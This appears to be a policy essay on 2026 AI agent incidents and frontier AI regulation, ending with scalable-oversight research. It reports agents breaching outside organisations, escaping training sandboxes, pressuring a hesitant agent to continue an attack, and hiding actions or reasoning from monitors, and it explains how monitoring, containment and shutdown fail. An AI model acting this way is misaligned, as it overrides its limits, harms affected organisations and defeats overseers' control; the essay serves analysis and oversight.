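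Monitoring and an incident response plan therefore both existed, but neither worked. OpenAI also had security controls, as its Preparedness Framework requires, and had tested them, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI 10%, the lowest mark of the twelve companies, for stating how secure its containment must be. Their criterion mainly concerns theft or escape of the model itself, so they did not predict the breach, but they had found a real gap in a related area.

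OpenAI also took time to stop the models. It reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, then found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the first alert. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's report describes administrator access to one research cluster, so "a big chunk" may be too strong, but "loss of control" seems fair. OpenAI itself calls the episode a warning shot about loss of control.

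Some agents did refuse to take part, because training had given them scruples. One reasoned that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent paused because it doubted that the attack was allowed, but it carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is reassuring for customers, but it also means the risk was highest inside the company, during the tests its framework relies on to measure danger.

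### Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

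These breaches happened because the isolation of the tests failed. Somebody needed to check the configuration before each run and review the logs afterwards, and the frameworks leave most of that to ordinary security practice. A capability threshold for cyberattacks would not have prevented the breaches, because the company already knew it was testing the models' hacking skills.

OpenAI's later disclosures are more worrying than the July breach in one respect, because the company often learned of incidents long after they happened. After the Hugging Face incident, it began reviewing about 50 petabytes of records of its models' activity. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the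 most severe case it had found, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

OpenAI published the first six incident reports under a new disclosure framework on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, on incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

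Outsiders made some incidents public. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). According to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unapproved edits and failed attempts to take over a note-taking tool. It also thinks heavy automated querying by agents may have contributed to an outage in May. The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its data, but complained about the effort needed to investigate such activity and identify who was behind it.

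On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times and disclosed only 27 of the cases. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, nearly 700 agents took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, whose security team then spent two weeks on repairs. The complaint also alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. Inc. Russia reports that it mentions Australian government websites too. A government needs to know quickly if an agent may have opened its health records, so that it can fix the vulnerability and warn the people affected. A framework should provide for this with a deadline for telling victims, but the deadline is of little use if the developer takes months to notice the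 intrusion.

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that the suit singles it out for risks every large developer faces. OpenAI has a point, because its long list of incidents may partly reflect how thoroughly it searched for them. But a low count at another company is evidence of good containment only if that company searched as thoroughly.

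### The pauses and the cancelled release

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was this cautious partly because Astra itself was close to the Critical cyber level, so some of the credit can go to the framework.

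On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error during training to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused again, this time covering training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts on 20 September. California's complaint gives five days, apparently counted from OpenAI's announcement on 25 September.

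OpenAI seems to have responded much faster in September than in July. If it began to pause on the day of the September escape, it responded in less than a day, compared with 11 days in July. However, the September escape showed that the repairs made over the summer had not closed every way out.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the training environment. They reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI fixed these problems and reported that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the agents in July had kept working for days.

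The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

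OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, is the best example of a company stopping before the public came to harm. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but dropped it because of how it behaved in tests, in the same month that the company was dealing with another escape. By mid-November, the timing of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain. Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI has not confirmed any link between the possible delay and the incidents.

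Anthropic's response was smaller. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Models practise tasks in these simulated settings, and Anthropic could suspend the riskier ones while continuing to train on the rest. It later decided separately to postpone its next frontier model until January.

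### Did the frameworks work or fail?

Defenders of the frameworks can point out that both companies stopped valuable work when no law required it. OpenAI halted training twice, cancelled a model and published an unusually frank account of its mistakes. It has also begun to report near misses. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It disclosed this within weeks of the event, whereas some earlier disclosures took months.

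Critics can reply that nobody at OpenAI halted the evaluation in late May or on 27 June, when doing so would have been easy. The company stopped after Hugging Face was breached, restarted, and had to stop again within a month. Others bore much of the burden, including Hugging Face's security team and Wikimedia's investigators. Bonta likewise argues in his lawsuit that users and outside platforms should not bear the cost of containing such attacks.

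The critics are right about the frameworks as they stood in July. The main rules were about how capable a model was and whether the company could train or release it, but the harm came from how the models behaved and how poorly OpenAI had contained them during a test. A better capability threshold would not have helped, since everyone involved knew the models were good at hacking. Even the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, the defenders' strongest example, did not come from a threshold, since the model's behaviour is not one of the three kinds of risk the Preparedness Framework tracks.

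Outsiders can't count on a pause that depends on a company's judgement, even though the defenders' case about the companies' judgement has been stronger since July and may well have improved further by now. Nobody outside OpenAI knew in advance what would trigger the September halt or what the company would have to show before ending it. OpenAI set the conditions, decided it had met them and announced the restart afterwards.

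One of OpenAI's new rules is more dependable. It requires staff to pause the activity after any of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June established that it was real. The new rule would therefore have required them to pause the evaluation two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, if someone had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

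## What do laws and government agreements require?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois put a few limits on how frontier developers regulate themselves. They let each developer write its own safety framework but require the developer to follow it. Only California's law was in force by December 2026. The European Commission has stronger powers, since it can test models itself and make companies withdraw them. The US federal government relies mainly on a voluntary accord and on testing that is called voluntary but may be less so in practice.

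### How California's SB 53 works

Before California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then asked a working group for a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", which SB 53 follows. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

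A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise. In return, they must disclose evidence that the government can use to check their claims and write better laws later. The report is broadly favourable to the law. Three people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

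The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years for that. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", subject to all of the law's duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company with an equally large model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the penalties clause names only large developers.

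A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside assessors were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

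The law's most useful clause makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, a company that broke its framework risked little more than embarrassment. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

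SB 53 provides for less verification than the slogan suggests. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model or inspect a developer. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final version requires none. An analysis for the California Legislature lists other late changes. One cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Another made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 began inside the companies.

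### What a developer has to report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of incident require harm to have already occurred. These are deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

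The Hugging Face breach is a hard case under this definition. No deaths or injuries appear to have followed, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a hacking test. California could reply that the test was supposed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would then have to show that the agents had deceived the company, rather than merely using routes that nobody was watching.

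If the breach did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. The 15 days run only from discovery, so the law sets no penalty for slow detection. The reporting rules also do not require a developer to warn the organisation attacked by its model.

California's attorney general alleges in his November lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of at least 80 losses of control. If SB 53 had required a separate report on each of the other 53, the maximum penalty for failing to report them would be $53 million. It is doubtful that the law required all of those reports, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly. The public would also learn little from the reports companies did file, because the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027.

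### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 partly makes up for the lack of inspections by protecting employees who report problems. Staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for complaints and keep their directors informed of the complaints.

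These protections are strong, but they don't cover everyone. A late amendment excluded contractors, and an engineer with no safety duties may not qualify either. California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of law-breaking.

SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. Even if they are right, the law probably would not cover what they told the evaluators, though it might have protected the same information if they had taken it to the attorney general. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would help the state, since they are better placed than a prosecutor to understand a technical warning.

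### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill than California's law. Its RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of these provisions. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the definition of a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power.

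Illinois followed in July. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a common template, which weakens the industry's complaint that every state has different requirements.

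| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
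| Framework | Public; describes the company's approach | Public; describes measures "in detail" | Public; describes the company's approach | Goes to the regulator unredacted |
| Outside check | Company describes how it uses outsiders | Company describes how it uses outsiders | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators in most cases; the Commission can also test models |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
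| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so it could require more detail in frameworks without a new law. Its power over registration is weaker. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), a large developer that does not file a disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, which adds up to $365,000 a year.

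### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their notes.

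The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These are better terms than most evaluators have had, because the company can't end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. However, it can hire a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to avoid displeasing it.

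The audit is also limited to checking whether the company published a framework, followed it and met its other duties. A company could therefore get a bad audit for breaking a specific promise, such as to stop training if a model passes a certain hacking test. Another company could get a good audit for keeping a vague promise, such as to "consider appropriate measures", even if its models are more dangerous.

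Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given a model's developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would therefore have had strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the least demanding certifier. Enrolment is the safer idea, and Illinois will need something like it before 2028.

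### Europe's Code and the Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to comply. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must still follow the Act and show by other means that they do.

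Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory developing a model for the European market first writes a framework and gives it unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company then identifies the model's systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

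The company compares those estimates with risk tiers it set earlier, leaving a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. If not, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back. By the release date, it normally has to give the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. It must also make people inside the company responsible for each risk and keep monitoring the model after release.

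The Code's incident rules fit the events of 2026 better than California's. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has died. Such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of the company. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a model that its developer never offers in Europe.

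Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines, which could reach $600 million for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

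Under the Code, European and American companies still choose their own risk tiers, so they too have a large say in what counts as acceptable risk. But the Commission can examine their full reasoning and reject it. The effectiveness of this oversight will depend more on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff to challenge a frontier developer than on the size of the fine.

### China's rules

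China regulates public AI services before release, mostly to control their content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their models produce and for the legality of their training data. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter.

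These measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. They would therefore largely not cover an incident like the July breach, which involved unreleased models in an internal test, if it happened in China. General cybersecurity law could still apply.

China addresses catastrophic risk mainly in guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and other bodies issued in September 2025, covers the risk that AI systems could escape human control. It recommends technical and organisational measures against this, but it is not a law and sets no penalties. China has stricter controls on public release than any US state, but they mainly concern content. The American laws concentrate on catastrophic risk and do not include such controls.

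Many other governments have built institutions faster than ways to check what companies do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, assesses how ready 24 countries were as of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study uses public information, so it may miss confidential arrangements.

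### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 fits on one page. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, looking especially at cyber, biological and chemical risks and at models that get into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
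- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- A committee of independent directors receives the findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to the three lines of defence in banking. It would also add an internal audit team, which neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework describes.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on dates, according to CNA. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have standards to audit against. The companies have 28 days to hire auditors,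 whereas the Illinois law gives developers about 18 months.

No part of the Accord is legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. It doesn't define independence or the qualifications an auditor needs, and it doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings. A company could hire a close business partner as its auditor, keep a damning report secret and still claim to have honoured the Accord. However, a company that lied about having an auditor might break state law, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

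The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force named after the administration's new term for AI in general, is responsible for following up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it will commission a study of AI risk and build a system through which developers can warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. For now, a company that reports late risks displeasing the administration but does not face a fine.

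### Is federal testing a licence?

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's essay *What Should Be Done*, published later that month, argues that the programme is really a licensing system. Its author helped write the administration's AI strategy and now works at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the question, though he writes that the views are not the company's.

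His main evidence is what happened to two models. He says that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, and that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Requiring a company to get permission before selling something is normally called licensing. If officials can stop a release in practice, it matters little that the order calls the testing voluntary.

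The essay's better objection is that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A formal licence comes with published criteria, and a company that is refused one can usually appeal. The June programme relied on classified testing, and according to the essay, even officials probably didn't know what would satisfy them. Delay is costly because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. The essay also argues that keeping the best models in a few hands would concentrate power and slow down defensive uses.

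He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. That looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI began releasing the more capable Astra in September and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. But later releases don't show that the process became clearer. He accepts that the government's security concerns are serious, and the July breaches made a testing requirement easier to justify. If officials are going to hold back models, an open licensing law would serve companies and the public better than private requests, because companies would know the standard and outsiders could see when the government had waived it.

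### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create federal rules for frontier developers. The original version would also have stopped states from adding new substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since revised the bill, and her 19 November outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

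The rework changes the bill from a federal ceiling to a federal floor, so states could keep experimenting with stricter rules. With a ceiling, Congress could have frozen state law at roughly California's level and prevented other states from copying the Illinois audit.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

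Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so it would not be covered when its developers knew least about it, unless it counted as part of an older product.

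Requiring developers to maintain a working off switch may be more useful than giving governments the power to order its use. In July, OpenAI wanted to shut down the models responsible but didn't find the last version in use until the 29th. Regular shutdown drills might have sped up that search, while a government order would not have.

Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but would need some to override a presidential veto.

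### Who sets the standard?

There is a good case for letting companies write the frameworks, because technical rules in a statute can go out of date within months. A law passed in early 2025 might sensibly have required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, but a year and a half later Astra could leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. California's legislators knew that even their definition of a frontier model would become outdated, so they told a state department to recommend updates every year. Three states now have nearly the same rules, and the largest developers supported at least some of them, which a more rigid law than SB 53 might not have achieved so soon.

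A developer that writes its own standard can change it when convenient. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will check its safeguards before it releases any model that passes a certain test. After a model passes, the company could delete the promise and release the model the next day without the check. SB 53's wording appears to allow this if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

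Real cases are less blatant. Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic has made its pause pledge conditional and redefined its CB-2 weapons threshold, and both changes may have been genuine improvements. The law allows a company to make such changes even if they weaken its commitments for its own convenience, as long as it explains them.

Liability can make frameworks vaguer. A company can owe a penalty for breaking a specific promise, but not for making only vague ones, so its lawyers have a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from the framework. New York requires detail, which works against this incentive, and its new office could make rules requiring specific thresholds.

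Companies need freedom to choose tests and safeguards, because those change with the technology. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, or to judge whether they have stayed within that limit. The European system comes closest to separating these roles, since a company proposes its own risk tiers and methods and a regulator can refuse them. American states could get part of the way with a small amendment that lets developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but requires them to tell the public 30 days before any weakening takes effect.

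## Can people oversee a system more capable than they are?

People often oversee experts who know more than they do. A hospital board can dismiss a surgeon without knowing how to operate, because it can see how the patients fare. Many AI researchers hope people can supervise models more capable than themselves in a similar way, with other models helping to judge the work. Experiments in 2026 gave this hope some support in cases where the gap in ability was modest and the researchers already knew the right answers. There is much less reason to expect this approach to work for a superintelligence.

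### What a framework assumes about its overseers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that overseers need enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. People who have responsibility without that control provide only an illusion of oversight. The parts of a safety framework differ in how much they rely on understanding and how much on control.

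| Part of a framework | What overseers must be able to do | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Set tasks that the model can fail, and get it to try | Weakens as hard tasks run out; breaks if the model can choose its score undetected |
| Risk models | List the ways the model could cause harm | Weakens as the list misses more |
| Monitoring | Recognise a harmful action or plan | Weakens as more actions become puzzling; breaks if the model no longer writes its plans down |
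| Containment | Find the ways out before the model does | Weakens, until one escape breaks it |
| Shutdown | Notice the problem in time and reach every copy | Holds until a copy is out of reach, then breaks |

People's understanding of what an AI system is doing mostly declines gradually as the system becomes more capable. At a hypothetical company, agents take a million actions a day, and reviewers can't tell whether 1,000 of them (0.1%) are safe. At ten minutes each, 21 people working eight-hour days could investigate them all. If a more capable model raised the share to 5%, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers. It would see the shortage coming and could slow the agents down or restrict them.

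Monitoring can fail abruptly if a new model no longer has to write down its plans, and capability tests can fail abruptly once a model can deliberately underperform without being detected. Developers run into trouble well before either happens. After Claude broke into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

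Shutting a model down requires less understanding of it than other forms of oversight do. Cutting the power stops any model, however intelligent, if every copy runs in buildings that the operators control. This stops being true as soon as a single copy runs elsewhere, and the operators may never regain control. Shutdown can also fail if people depend on the model too much to switch it off. Even when no copy has escaped, finding them all can take days, as it did at OpenAI in July.

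The least demanding form of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. But nobody could take over work that only a superintelligence can do, so a handover would mean abandoning the work. Overseers would therefore depend heavily on detecting errors, and most research on supervising stronger models tries to preserve their ability to do so.

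### Critique, debate and chains of overseers

In scalable oversight, weaker overseers try to judge the work of stronger systems with help from AI. This relies on work being easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku that may take an hour to solve but a minute to check.

In AI-assisted critique, one model looks for faults in another's work and a person checks the faults it reports. Nobody has time to search a 40,000-line program for a hidden back door, but if a critic points to one line and supplies an input that opens the back door, an engineer can test the claim by running the program on that input. The engineer has to run the test because critics also invent faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Whether critique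 keeps working depends on whether models get better at finding faults faster than their answers get harder to criticise.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws.

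A judge can decide a debate between two models without following the whole argument. Suppose the models disagree about whether a trial shows that a drug is safe. One says the trial left out patients who became ill, and the other denies it. They narrow the dispute to whether 40 names are missing from one spreadsheet, so the judge only has to check the spreadsheet. In theory, perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could lead a judge with modest resources to the right answer on problems in a class called NEXP, whose solutions can be far too long for the judge to read. Real models have limited computing power and don't argue perfectly.

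A chain of overseers splits a large gap in ability into smaller ones. People check a model slightly more capable than they are, come to trust it, and use it to check a stronger model, which then checks an even stronger one. If a dishonest model passes one of these checks, it oversees the next model.

### Ratings for overseers and escape artists

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often such chains would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get around oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it.

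| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Mostly the Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Mostly the Houdini | 10.0% |
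| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Mostly the Guard | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gave the better answer. They then calculated separate ratings for how well the model played each role in each game. If G is the Guard's rating in a game and H is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is:

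1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that skill at a game rises linearly with general ability, except at very low and very high ability, where it stays flat. A toddler loses every game of chess, and someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't improve by getting smarter. Real overseers would want a game in which the Guard (the overseer) starts with an advantage and gains more from greater ability than the Houdini (the system trying to evade oversight) does.

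A chain works only if every step succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the steps' chances of success together and looked for the number of steps that gave the best result. The table shows the results for a gap of 400 points in general ability, and the chances generally fall as the gap grows. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random players almost never win.

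The bad result for Backdoor Code may be slightly too pessimistic. More capable Houdinis won more often because they wrote more back doors that worked, though these were no better hidden. That advantage should shrink once every model can write a working back door. On the other hand, the back doors were simpler than a real attack would be, and often obvious to people.

### A worked example

An invented game shows why adding steps helps only up to a point. The Guard starts with a 300-point advantage, perhaps because it can read the Houdini's logs, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. The Guard succeeds with probability 1/(1+10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the gap in general ability minus 300. The total gap in general ability is 400 points.

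| Equal steps | Gap at each step | *d* | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | −100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | −167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 100 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 50 | −250 | 81% | 18% |

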